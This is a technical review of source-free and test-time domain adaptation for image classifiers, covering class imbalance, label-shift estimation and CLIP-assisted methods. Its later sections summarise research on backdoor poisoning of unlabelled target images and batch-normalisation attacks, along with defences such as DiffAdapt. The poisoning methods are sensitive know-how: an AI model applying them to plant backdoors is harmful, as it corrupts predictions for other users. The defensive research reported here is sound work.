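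Class imbalance leaves the model with few examples of the rare classes. Label shift means that the class frequencies the model learned in training don't match those in the target data. For example, a classifier trained mostly on cars tends to label an ambiguous image as a car, which will often be wrong if the target consists mostly of bicycles. Without target labels, the user can't measure either problem directly.

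### How the diversity loss moves correct predictions

Suppose the target has three classes with true shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. If a model classifies every image correctly and with full confidence, its average prediction equals those shares, and the entropy of that average is

$$-(0.80\ln 0.80+0.15\ln 0.15+0.05\ln 0.05)=0.61\ \text{nats}$$

SHOT's diversity loss is lowest when this entropy reaches $\ln 3=1.10$, which requires equal shares. A model that classifies every example correctly can therefore lower this loss by misassigning examples from the largest class to the rare ones.

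SHOT's other two terms resist this. Take an image of the largest class that has the correct pseudo-label, and suppose the model gives it a probability of $\varepsilon$ for the rarest class and $1-\varepsilon$ for the correct one. With the other predictions still perfect, and SHOT's usual weight of 0.3 on the pseudo-labels, the slope of the total loss in $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac{0.3}{1-\varepsilon}}_{\text{pseudo-label}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{0.05}{0.80}}_{\text{diversity}}$$

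The diversity part is $-2.77$. The sum turns negative once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.08 and stays negative until about 0.95. So if the model gives the rarest class more than an 8% chance, training pushes the image towards that class, even though its pseudo-label is right. This calculation assumes that each image's output can change independently, which the network's shared weights prevent, and the effect weakens as the model assigns more images to the rare classes. Even so, it suggests that the risk is mostly to uncertain predictions, and a domain gap produces many of them.

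If the predictions became perfectly even, the model would misclassify at least 46.7% of the images, because it would assign only a third of them to a class that contains 80%. Older adaptation methods that align the source and target features as a whole have a similar problem. Tan and colleagues cite a theorem which implies that, when class shares differ strongly between the two domains, making their features more alike raises the lowest total error that any classifier can reach across them.

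### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Overall accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly, so the common classes dominate it. Tan and colleagues use per-class accuracy instead, which gives every class the same weight:

$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_{kk}}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in class $k$ and $n_{kk}$ the number of those that the model classifies correctly. The two measures miss different failures, as the three-class example shows:

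| Outcome | Entropy of average prediction | Overall accuracy (%) | Per-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image correct | 0.61 | 100 | 100 |
| Rarest class absorbed by the largest | 0.42 | 95.0 | 66.7 |
| Largest class spread out until all shares are equal | 1.10 | 53.3 | 80.6 |

Studies of uneven data should report both overall accuracy and accuracy averaged over classes. Overall accuracy can drop only slightly when a model misses every image of a rare class, while the per-class average can stay fairly high when a model misclassifies nearly half of all images, if most of the errors are in a few large classes.

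### Measured damage to SHOT

*Imbalance-Agnostic Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Avatar Prototype Alignment* reports results on its VisDA-I benchmark, which samples the VisDA images so that the class sizes form a long tail, with the largest class 10, 50 or 100 times the size of the smallest. The source classes can follow either of two opposite orders from largest to smallest. The target can follow either of those orders or keep VisDA's original, roughly balanced mix. The table shows the results for one source order at a ratio of 100.

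| Target mix | Source model, overall (%) | Source model, per class (%) | SHOT, overall (%) | SHOT, per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the source | 53.5 | 46.8 | 82.1 | 65.3 |
| Original mix | 54.6 | 47.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Opposite order | 37.1 | 47.3 | 25.3 | 52.2 |

Before adaptation, accuracy on each class barely changes with the class proportions in the target data, because the same model is classifying the same kinds of object. Overall accuracy still varies by more than 17 points, solely because the proportions differ.

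SHOT's per-class accuracy is about the same whether the target has the source's skew or the original class mix, so imbalance alone does little further harm here. Accuracy drops by 12 points when the target reverses the source's order of class frequencies. The skewed source also lowers accuracy. The same study measured a per-class accuracy of 79.4% when SHOT started from VisDA's full source data and adapted to the original target.

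In the reversed case, adaptation lowers overall accuracy by 12 points but raises per-class accuracy by 5, so reporting only per-class accuracy would make this look like a success. The damage depends strongly on how severe the shift is. On the same reversed task, SHOT raises overall accuracy from 43.0% to 69.8% at a ratio of 10, but lowers it from 33.3% to 30.2% at a ratio of 50.

NRC does much better on the reversed task at a ratio of 100, reaching 53.8% overall and 65.1% per class. Since NRC also has a diversity loss, that loss cannot be the only cause of SHOT's collapse. SHOT also freezes a classifier that learned the wrong class proportions. Running SHOT without the diversity loss on these tasks would show how much the loss and the frozen classifier each contribute.

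Small differences in these tables mean little. When both domains have the second of the two orders, SHOT's overall accuracy is 43.7% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 81.6% at a ratio of 100, although the milder imbalance should be easier.

Reversed long tails are also an extreme test. Tan and colleagues introduced them in 2019, drawing class sizes from a Pareto distribution and making the largest classes in the source the smallest in the target. They tested ten adaptation methods that use the source data. On handwritten and printed digits, eight did worse on average than no adaptation. On 40 classes of DomainNet, where they kept the naturally occurring shift, only one did. For Office-Home they report seven doing worse, but three of the averages in that table do not match the results for the individual tasks, and recalculating them reduces the count to four.

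### How pseudo-labels erase a class

SHOT bases its pseudo-labels on class centroids, and rare classes get worse centroids. Suppose the model gives a class a probability of 0.9 on each of its own images and 0.02 on every other image. Images from other classes then contribute only 0.6% of the weight in the class's first centroid if the class makes up 80% of the target data, but 42% if it makes up 3%. The rare class's centroid therefore lies much closer to the average of the whole dataset, so it can attract unrelated images or lose its own to a similar, larger class. SHOT recalculates the centroids from the resulting labels, which helps only if most of those labels are right.

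An adapted model can also fail on every image of a class. *Reviewing the Forgotten Classes for Domain Adaptation of Black-Box Predictors* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2024) studied users who never receive the source model's weights. Such a user sends target images to the provider's model and trains a new model on its predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that with each of two leading methods of this kind, DINE and BETA, the new model had 0% accuracy on some classes in more than nine of the twelve Office-Home tasks.

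Minority class forgetting can occur even when the target classes are perfectly balanced. The forgotten classes are those the source model seldom predicts because the domain gap makes them hard to recognise. The new model sees few examples with those labels and learns to assign the remaining images to classes it sees more often.

DINE forgets classes even though it includes a diversity loss. With 65 classes, losing one lowers the highest possible entropy of the average prediction only from 4.17 to 4.16 nats. It also lowers mean per-class accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so researchers should report the accuracy of the worst class too. A user without labels can at least count the predictions for each class and look for classes with none, including after a defence that distils the source model, such as AdaptGuard.

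The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Reviewing the Forgotten Classes (RFC), gives extra training to the classes most at risk:

1. Rank the classes by how few predictions they receive, and again by how uncertain those predictions are. Add the two ranks and select the worst fifth of the classes.
2. In each selected class, keep the images whose labels the model finds easiest to fit, since these are the most likely to be correct.
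3. Train on these images again, in lightly and heavily altered versions, with a loss that limits the effect of wrong labels.
4. After a few passes, replace distillation with a method that gives neighbouring images similar predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that this spreads predictions more evenly over the classes.

Uncertainty matters in step 1 because a rare class may have few predictions simply due to its rarity. Without uncertainty, average accuracy on Office-Home fell from 72.9% to 72.2%.

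Step 2 keeps a larger fraction of the images when a class has very few. For a class with $N_c$ predicted images, the fraction is

$$r_c=\min\left\{1,\ 0.4\sqrt{\frac{N_{median}}{N_c}}\right\}$$

where $N_{median}$ is the median count among the selected classes. With 4 predicted images and a median of 20, RFC keeps three images, whereas a flat 40% would keep one. In one Office-Home task, this adjustment raised a class with four predictions from 0% to 45.2%. In another, none of the source model's four predictions for a class was correct, and the class reached only 5.3%. The method can amplify a weak signal from the source model but has little to work with when there is none.

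### Estimating the target shares

If the user knew the class proportions in the target data, the diversity loss could push predictions toward those proportions instead of equal ones. Counting the model's predictions for each class gives a first estimate of the proportions, but it is biased because the model confuses some classes more than others.

The standard correction uses the source model's confusion matrix. Let $C_{jk}$ be the probability that the model predicts class $j$ for an image of class $k$, measured on labelled source images, and let $r_j$ be the share of target images that it assigns to class $j$. If each class looks the same in both domains, then

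$$r_j=\sum_k C_{jk}\,q_k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat q=C^{-1}r$$

Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of the images in each of two classes, A and B. If 20% of the target images belong to A, the model assigns $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=26\%$ of all target images to A. Solving $0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.26$ for A's share $p$ recovers the true value, $(0.26-0.10)/0.80=20\%$.

Now suppose that the target is evenly split but A looks different there, so the model recognises only half of its images. The model assigns $0.5\times0.5+0.1\times0.5=30\%$ of the images to A, and the formula gives A a share of 25% instead of the true 50%. This looks like a large label shift, although there is none, because the formula treats every change in the predictions as a change in the class shares. Its central assumption is that each class looks the same in the source and the target, which is false by definition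 in model adaptation.

Tan and colleagues tested an estimator of this type, BBSE, which corrects only for label shift. On their imbalanced Office-Home tasks it averaged 44.3%, against 51.6% with no adaptation. It was also the only method that scored below the unadapted model on DomainNet. Calculating $C$ also requires labelled source images, which a source-free user does not have.

A simpler approach is to reduce the domain gap first and then count only confident predictions. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, train for three passes to align the two domains, then count the target images whose top predicted probability exceeds 0.5. The resulting class shares were generally close to the true ones, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. But the alignment uses labelled source images.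 Without this alignment, a source model is likely to be less confident about the classes that changed most, so the same count would underestimate them.

An outside model provides a more independent estimate. The avatar prototype study compared the number of pseudo-labels in each class with the true number:

$$d=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|n_k^{pseudo}-n_k^{true}|}{n_k^{true}}$$

On the reversed VisDA-I task, CLIP had a much smaller discrepancy than the source model. CLIP was not trained on the provider's data, so the provider's class mix does not bias it, though it has other biases.

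### Methods that need the source data

Two methods show what becomes possible when the source images are available, and which of their ingredients a source-free user could borrow.

COAL, the method of Tan and colleagues, uses class-balanced self-training. After each pass, it groups the target images by predicted class and trains on the most confident 5% of each class, raising this proportion in steps of 5 points up to 30%. It selects within each class because selecting the most confident images overall would fill the training set with the easiest classes. COAL also draws the source images in class-balanced batches and pulls the target features towards movable class prototypes. It averaged 58.9% on the imbalanced Office-Home tasks, about 7 points above a model without adaptation. Removing the self-training reduced its average on eight tasks from 77.4% to 72.2%.

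COAL's selection step needs no source data, but it cannot correct errors in the model's predicted class proportions. It takes the same fraction of images from each predicted class, so the selected images keep the same proportions. If the model assigns no images to a class, COAL selects none for it.

Balanced source batches matter at least as much for the older methods. On one digit task, they raised MCD's accuracy from 20.2% to 77.2% and DANN's from 42.8% to 77.3%, while COAL gained less than one percentage point. In model adaptation, only the provider can balance the source batches.

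Sun and colleagues instead adjust the pseudo-labels, using the estimated ratio $M_k$ of target to source shares:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_k\ \frac{p_k(x)}{1.5+\exp(-\sqrt{M_k})}$$

A class that has become more common gets a larger weight. The weights range from 0.40 to 0.67, so the adjustment cannot overturn a prediction with a probability above 62.5%. This is a cautious version of the textbook correction, which multiplies each probability by $M_k$ and assumes that only the class shares have changed. For two classes with $M_k$ values of 4 and 1/4, the textbook correction raises the first class relative to the second by a factor of 16, and this formula by a factor of 1.3. The caution makes sense when both the estimated shares and the probabilities are unreliable.

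With this adjustment, the method averaged 67.2% on imbalanced Office-Home, against 65.3% for SENTRY, the best earlier method in the comparison. On Clipart→Product, the source model reached 51.9%, aligning the features raised this to 66.6%, and the adjustment added another 2.4 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from feature alignment, which needs source images. The adjustment needs only the source class shares, which a provider could disclose without releasing any images.

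Sun and colleagues also tried drawing target images evenly from the pseudo-labelled classes. This lowered per-class accuracy by about a point, perhaps because it repeats the same few images of each rare class, including those with wrong labels.

### ISFDA and its source-balanced start

ISFDA (2021) was the first method designed for uneven classes without source data. It starts from a source model trained on class-balanced batches. During adaptation, it treats a prediction as reliable when the top class scores well above the second. It corrects the labels of uncertain images, a step called secondary label correction. It also introduces the training images gradually, in a curriculum, and draws features of the same class together while separating the classes.

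ISFDA is designed for a long-tailed source and a target with class frequencies in the reverse order. In later reruns of this case, it clearly outperforms SHOT and has a smaller advantage over NRC. On the reversed VisDA-I task with an imbalance ratio of 100, ISFDA reaches 59.6% overall accuracy and 67.0% average per-class accuracy.

ISFDA's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. On the Office-Home version of the benchmark, which includes matched, reversed and original mixes, ISFDA averages 65.0%, SHOT 65.4% and NRC 64.7%. Even with reversed mixes, the result depends on the direction of the reversal. On Clipart→Product, ISFDA leads NRC 66.4% to 64.6% in one direction and trails it 56.8% to 59.4% in the other.

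Some of the VisDA-I figures for ISFDA look doubtful. At a ratio of 100, its results on three targets are 83.9%, 59.6% and 78.6% with one source order, and 84.1%, 59.6% and 78.2% with the opposite order. A balanced source model could explain why the order makes so little difference, but at a ratio of 50 the first of these pairs differs by 25 points, so one set of results may contain an error. ISFDA's average at a ratio of 100 is therefore not reliable enough to rank it above NRC.

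### Avatar prototypes and CLIP

*Imbalance-Agnostic Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Avatar Prototype Alignment* proposes T-CPGA, which works with an ordinary source model, whereas ISFDA requires a balanced one. T-CPGA makes no assumptions about the class distribution of the source or target data.

1. Train a small generator to produce feature vectors that the frozen source classifier assigns to a requested class. A second loss makes vectors of the same class similar and vectors of different classes dissimilar. These avatar prototypes stand in for the missing source data.
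2. Label each target image by combining CLIP's prediction with one based on the adapting model's centroids. Whichever has the larger gap between its top two classes gets more weight.
3. Pull each target image's features towards the prototype of its label, with more weight on confident labels.
4. Train a second classifier on the target labels, so that it learns the target's class mix. Average its predictions with those of the frozen source classifier.

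The way T-CPGA converts the gaps into weights limits each model's weight in step 2 to 73%. CLIP therefore always has a substantial influence, with a weight of at least 27%, even when its prediction is uncertain.

The results are far better than those of the other methods, but CLIP accounts for most of the difference:

| Overall accuracy (%) | Office-Home version | VisDA-I, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
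| SHOT | 65.4 | 58.2 |
| NRC | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| ISFDA | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| CPGA, the same approach without CLIP | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP alone, with no adaptation | 76.1 | 84.6 |
| T-CPGA | 77.7 | 90.8 |

CLIP beats every earlier method without using the source model. T-CPGA's adaptation procedure improves on CLIP by only 1.6 points on Office-Home, but by 6.2 on VisDA-I. CPGA, which uses the prototypes but not CLIP, does worse than SHOT on Office-Home, so the prototypes do not explain T-CPGA's robustness to class imbalance.

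The adaptation can still be worthwhile for a user who needs a small model. With MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, T-CPGA averaged 84.9% on Clipart→Product, close to the 86.1% of a ResNet-50. Fine-tuning CLIP on its own pseudo-labels made it worse on both target domains tested. All these benchmarks contain everyday objects, which CLIP recognizes well because it was trained on web images. CLIP's lead could disappear on medical scans or factory parts.

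### Stronger backbones

*Rethinking the Backbone in Class Imbalanced Federated Source Free Domain Adaptation* (September 2025) replaces the network instead of the adaptation method. In its federated setting, several clients adapt copies of the source model to their own unlabelled images, and a server averages the results. The study uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained on 142 million images, as a frozen backbone, and the clients train only the small layers on top.

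On Office-Home, accuracy averaged over five adaptation methods rises from 63.2% with a ResNet-50 to 79.8% with the larger of two DINOv2 models. The choice of method matters much less. ISFDA, which was designed for imbalance, has no advantage over SHOT. It reaches 64.1% with the ResNet-50 and 79.8% with the larger DINOv2 model, while SHOT reaches 64.7% and 81.2%. However, this benchmark's imbalance is milder than a reversed long tail.

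The study concludes that foundation models also reduce the effects of class imbalance. A separate experiment with SHOT, which varied the balance of each domain in turn, supports this only in part:

| Target accuracy (%) | Both balanced | Target imbalanced | Source imbalanced | Both imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| DINOv2, small | 76.8 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 71.4 |
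| DINOv2, larger | 82.6 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 78.1 |

The stronger backbones make every column much better, but imbalance in both domains still lowers results by 5.4 points with the small DINOv2 model and 4.5 with the larger one, compared with 4.2 with the ResNet-50. They help with the domain gap but leave the loss from imbalance about the same. That loss shrank only when source and target came from the same domain, from 4.4 points to about 3.

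Imbalance in the source hurts more than imbalance in the target with all three networks. The provider's training choices therefore matter even here, and balanced batches recovered much of the accuracy that the source model itself had lost. The user also has to trust the supplier of the frozen backbone, because the backbone can carry its own backdoor, as Yang and colleagues showed with BADBONE.

### Images with several labels

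The diversity loss does even more harm when an image can belong to several classes at once. A street scene may contain a car, a person and a traffic sign, so the model gives each class its own yes-or-no probability. Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* that the loss then pushes the average probability of every class towards 0.5. When predictions are confident, this pushes the model to find each class in half of the images.

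For a class that appears in 3% of images, perfect predictions have an entropy of 0.13 nats, but the loss is lowest at $\ln 2=0.69$, where the average predicted probability is 50%. This target stays at 50% however many classes there are, whereas equal shares among 65 mutually exclusive classes would be only 1.5% each. Büyükbaş and colleagues call the 50% target "systematically wrong" for rare classes.

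They also published the first benchmark for this setting, with five tasks from aerial photographs, everyday pictures, clip art and driving scenes. They extended SHOT and three newer methods to multiple labels. Half of the extended methods failed to improve on the unadapted source model, and none improved on it in two of the five tasks. Besides the diversity loss, centroid labels and ordinary confidence scores contribute to these failures because they rely on each image having a single class.

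MPACT, the method proposed by Büyükbaş and colleagues, was the only one to improve on the source model in all five tasks. It computes each class's prototype only from images in which the model predicts that the class is present. This keeps a rare class's prototype from drifting towards the average image. MPACT still includes the diversity loss, and they acknowledge that they have not resolved its mismatch with rare classes.

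### Choosing by what is known about the mix

A user who has good reason to expect roughly equal classes can run SHOT or NRC unchanged. Counting the predictions for each class before and after adaptation is still worthwhile, because a class can vanish from the predictions even when the target data is balanced.

If the target shares are known, for example from sales records or hospital statistics, the user can replace the uniform target in the diversity loss with the known shares $q$:

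$$\mathcal{L}_{div}'=D_{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k\log\frac{\hat p_k}{q_k}$$

In the three-class example, perfect predictions now give a loss of zero, the lowest possible value, so minimizing the loss does not move correct predictions into the rare classes. The loss still prevents the model from assigning every image to one class, but it does not measure whether the images in each class belong there.

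If the class shares are unknown, labelling a small random sample by hand may be the best option. With 200 images, the estimate for a class with a true share of 5% will usually be within 3 percentage points. That is crude for a single rare class but enough to distinguish a balanced target from one where a class makes up 80%. Sun and colleagues found that their adjustment requires only a rough estimate of the class shares.

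When nobody can label even that many images, CLIP can estimate the class shares and help check the labels for everyday objects, though CLIP alone may be good enough, which is worth checking first. Specialised classes have no comparable outside reference. If a severe shift seems likely, the VisDA-I results favour NRC over SHOT. Switching off SHOT's diversity loss would be risky, because on Office-Home, adapting with the entropy loss alone gave worse results than not adapting at all.

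ISFDA is a reasonable choice only if the provider trained the source model on balanced batches and the target classes are probably skewed the opposite way from the source classes. Whichever method the user picks, an honest provider can help by training on balanced batches and publishing the number of source images in each class.

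## Screening target data for poisoned samples, before and after deployment

All the methods for handling class imbalance assume the target images are genuine. Someone who supplies those images can put a backdoor into the adapted model even when the model provider is honest. If the model keeps adapting after deployment, anyone who can submit an image may be able to change the predictions other users get.

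### Planting a backdoor without touching a label

In the poisoning study by Sheng and colleagues, the attacker has no labels to falsify, so they put the trigger only on images of the target class and rely on the pseudo-labels to link the two. If the target class is "alarm clock", the source model gives most of the clocks the right pseudo-label and trains on them. Because no other images carry the trigger, it becomes an easy sign of the class, and the model later classifies a bicycle with the trigger as an alarm clock.

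Adaptation without labels is poor at teaching a network new features, so the trigger has to be something that a pre-trained network already responds to. One of the two triggers is the Hello Kitty picture from the Blended attack, and the other is a universal perturbation. To make the perturbation, the attacker trains a surrogate network on labelled target images, then computes one pattern that pushes most images towards the target class. The pattern fills a square 100 or 120 pixels wide, or about 20% to 30% of an image at the usual input size of 224 by 224.

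An attacker who selects images using CLIP's predictions instead of true labels can also poison images that CLIP assigns to another class but still gives a high probability of showing the target class. With the perturbation trigger on Office-Home, using CLIP's predictions instead of true labels raised the average attack success rate against SHOT from 75.8% to 90.7%. The extra images may explain the increase, since they add more poison and the source model is likely to give the target pseudo-label to images that CLIP finds similar to that class.

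On Office, the perturbation trigger had an average attack success rate of 81.6% against SHOT. Clean accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 85.7% for unpoisoned data, so even a user who could measure accuracy would not notice the attack.

The trigger is a perturbation made with an adversarial method, so it might fool even a model that never saw it in training. The main results include no test of the trigger on a model adapted to clean data. But the defended models described below respond to the same trigger only 2.6% of the time on Office-Home, so the trigger alone probably has little effect on that dataset.

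In most of the experiments, the attacker poisoned the whole target class, about 2.5% of the target set. Poisoning fewer images lowered the attack success rate. A supplier who provides the entire collection can easily poison the whole class, unlike someone who slips a few images into a public source.

### DiffAdapt and its class-wide weights

Sheng and colleagues published the attack at the AAAI conference in 2025 together with a defence, DiffAdapt. A poisoned image of a clock has two features that point to its class, the clock and the trigger. If noise obscures one, the other still supports the prediction. Predictions for poisoned images should therefore change less than those for clean images when the user adds random noise.

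1. Adapt the source model to the target images with SHOT or NRC as usual. The result, $f$, may contain a backdoor.
2. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to every image and measure how far the prediction moves.
3. Average these distances over all images with the same pseudo-label.
4. Adapt again, multiplying each image's loss by the average for its class.

In symbols, with $\hat y$ for the pseudo-labels that $f$ assigns:

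$$\delta(x_i)=\big\|f(x_i+\epsilon)-f(x_i)\big\|, \qquad w(x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_j=\hat y_i]\,\delta(x_j)}{\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_j=\hat y_i]}$$

The weight $w$ is set per class, so every image with the pseudo-label "alarm clock" gets the same weight, whether or not it carries the trigger. Suppose a class has 40 images, and predictions move by 0.05 for poisoned images and 0.25 for clean ones. If all 40 are poisoned, the class gets a weight of 0.05, a fifth of what other classes get. If only 10 are poisoned, the weight is the average, 0.20, and the poisoned images keep four-fifths of their normal influence. The 30 clean images also lose a fifth of theirs, which matters most if the class is already rare.

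Weighting each image by its own distance would avoid this. Sheng and colleagues chose averages because some clean images are extremely sensitive to noise, and relying heavily on these outliers would make training less stable. In their experiments, averaging loses few clean images because the attacker usually poisons the entire class.

The table gives the average ASR when the attacker has true labels. SSDA uses the central idea of CLP, a pruning method. miniDomainNet is a 40-class subset of DomainNet.

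| ASR (%) | No defence | CLP | Fine-pruning | DiffAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, Blended, SHOT | 47.8 | 33.6 | 45.5 | 30.1 |
| Office, Blended, NRC | 77.7 | 57.0 | 75.4 | 31.7 |
| Office, perturbation, SHOT | 81.6 | 42.0 | 62.7 | 15.4 |
| Office, perturbation, NRC | 57.6 | 15.1 | 41.3 | 6.0 |
| Office-Home, Blended, SHOT | 80.8 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| Office-Home, Blended, NRC | 86.9 | 81.5 | 67.4 | 66.6 |
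| Office-Home, perturbation, SHOT | 75.8 | 52.0 | 38.2 | 2.6 |
| Office-Home, perturbation, NRC | 48.6 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| miniDomainNet, Blended, SHOT | 45.2 | 48.0 | 28.9 | 19.3 |
| miniDomainNet, Blended, NRC | 50.3 | 55.2 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| miniDomainNet, perturbation, SHOT | 77.5 | 59.5 | 27.4 | 20.2 |
| miniDomainNet, perturbation, NRC | 51.4 | 41.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 |

DiffAdapt works well against the perturbation trigger but poorly against Blended. On Office-Home with SHOT, Blended still succeeds on 69.6% of triggered images after DiffAdapt is applied, and fine-pruning does better. DiffAdapt also has almost no effect in some cases, which can't be seen from the averages. On DSLR→Amazon, it lowers SHOT's attack success rate under Blended only from 48.4% to 47.0%.

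The noise may be part of the problem. It changes pixel values by up to 0.25, half the limit for the perturbation trigger, and could hide the fainter picture that Blended spreads over the whole image. A class poisoned with Blended would then look no more stable than any other. The network also matters, since DiffAdapt lowers the ASR under the same attack on Office-Home from 87.9% to 37.9% with a ResNet-101, a far larger drop than with the ResNet-50.

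Clean accuracy falls by about 2 to 4.5 points compared with adaptation to unpoisoned data, and the computation doubles. The effect on unpoisoned data also matters because the user doesn't know whether the data are poisoned, but the main tables report neither this effect nor attacked accuracy.

As published, the formula does not rescale the weights. If predictions typically move by 0.2, the weighted losses shrink to a fifth and the model learns more slowly. SHOT's diversity loss, which applies to the average prediction and not to single images, would keep its full strength. A run with equal weights of the same average size would show how much of the benefit comes from slower learning. (The paper's conclusion describes DiffAdapt as exchanging background areas between images, which contradicts its own method section and is probably left over from an earlier version.)

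A user could also look for the trigger directly. Each of the two triggers looks the same in every poisoned image, so averaging the images in each pseudo-class should blur the ordinary content and leave the trigger visible. This takes almost no computation, but it would miss triggers that vary from image to image. Sheng and colleagues do not report trying it.

No independent test of DiffAdapt seems to have appeared, though related attacks have. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) considers a user who adapts a model by having people label the new images it classifies with the least confidence. The attacker again poisons images without changing what they show, so honest annotators label them correctly and checking the labels does not prevent the backdoor. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies an attacker who has access only to the data and poisons models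 that group images without labels, so there are no labels to check.

### How one input can change the answer to another

DiffAdapt needs the whole target set in advance and time to adapt twice. Test-time adaptation allows neither, because the model starts classifying immediately and updates itself on each batch of inputs it receives. Sheng and colleagues expect backdoors to be harder to plant this way, since each update is small. But test-time adaptation also lets an attacker change the model's answer for an unaltered image that someone else submitted.

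The fastest route is batch normalisation, which rescales the output $z$ of each channel:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

An ordinary deployed network uses the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ from training. Many test-time methods replace them with the values for the current batch, which corrects for changes such as fog or sensor noise. The simplest method, TeBN, does only this. TENT also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ with a gradient step that, much like SHOT's entropy loss, makes the predictions more confident.

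Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over 190 ordinary images, and an attacker adds 10 images for which its value is 20. The mean of the batch rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. Before the attack, an ordinary image with a value of 2 was two standard deviations above the mean. The attacker hasn't altered this image, but its normalised value is now $(2-1)/4.5\approx0.2$, so the feature has little effect on later layers.

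A malicious input can also harm later users through TENT's gradient step, because the updated $\gamma$ and $\beta$ normally take effect from the next batch.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned the first route into an attack. Their attacker knows the current weights and can see the other images in the batch. To make the model give the wrong label $y'$ to an untouched image $x'$, the attacker solves

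$$\min_{X_{mal}}\ L\Big(f\big(x';\,\theta(X_{mal}\cup X_{benign})\big),\,y'\Big)$$

where $\theta(\cdot)$ is the model after it has adapted to the whole batch. This is PGD with a twist, since the attacker changes some images in order to alter the prediction for another. Wu and colleagues simplified the problem by ignoring the gradient step and attacking only the normalisation statistics. The attacker then doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

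On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and snow, five malicious images in a batch of 200 changed TeBN's prediction to the chosen wrong label in 80.8% of trials. Ten malicious images succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials against each of the six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar set of small images in ten classes, ten malicious images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and 40 were needed to reach 83% or more. The attack can also aim to reduce accuracy across the whole batch. With 20 malicious images per batch, TeBN's error on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0%.

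In these tests, the malicious images could contain any valid pixel values, so a person might have spotted them. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255, which is hard to see, they needed 32 malicious images for near-certain success on ImageNet-C.

They also tried two repairs. A source model trained on adversarial examples resisted small numbers of malicious images, but 32 of them still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The other repair mixes the batch statistics with those from training:

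$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_{train}+(1-\tau)\mu_{batch}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma^2_{train}+(1-\tau)\sigma^2_{batch}$$

With $\tau=0.6$, the mean in the example above would move by 0.4 instead of 1. Together, the two repairs lowered the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20% on ImageNet-C. A larger $\tau$ gives more protection, but above 0.6 the model loses accuracy because it no longer adapts enough.

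### How much does the attacker have to know?

Few real attackers can read a model's current weights and its other users' images. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only submit images, sees no outputs, and prepares the poison on a surrogate model trained on similar data.

Ten such images lowered the accuracy of TTT, a method that adapts to one image at a time, from 76.20% to 41.83%. TTT rotates the image, trains the network to predict the rotation, then classifies the image with the updated network. Wu and colleagues had left out single-image methods because they considered each prediction independent. Predictions are independent only if the model returns to its original weights after every image, and the version of TTT that Cong and colleagues attacked keeps its updates because they make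 it more accurate.

The 34-point drop also depends on timing. When one input in ten was poisoned, test-time training (TTT) lost 6.1 points. Cong and colleagues tried four defences, including adversarial training and reducing the inputs' colour depth, and found none effective.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both attacks exaggerate the danger, because Wu's attacker sees private data and current weights, and Cong's injects all the poison before normal use begins. They propose a more realistic test in which the attacker knows the original model, sees only their own inputs and the model's answers to them, and shares the stream with other users. They modified the older attacks to fit these rules and added two of their own. The table shows the error on untouched CIFAR-10-C images when the poison is spread evenly over the stream.

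| Error (%) | TENT | RPL | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.7 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Wu's attack, modified | 26.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Cong's attack, modified | 33.8 | 22.4 | 23.4 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| New attack with uncertain poison | 73.9 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| New attack with confident poison | 54.1 | 52.0 | 45.2 | 26.8 | 18.1 | 19.1 |

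Su and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. This is right for the older attacks, and CoTTA and ROID also withstand the new ones. But TENT and RPL, which train on every input without filtering, fail badly under the new attacks. TENT's error then exceeds the unadapted source model's 43.8%, so a user would do better not to adapt at all than to use TENT. On ImageNet-C, however, TENT's error under the strongest attack is 78.0%, still below the unadapted model's 82.1%.

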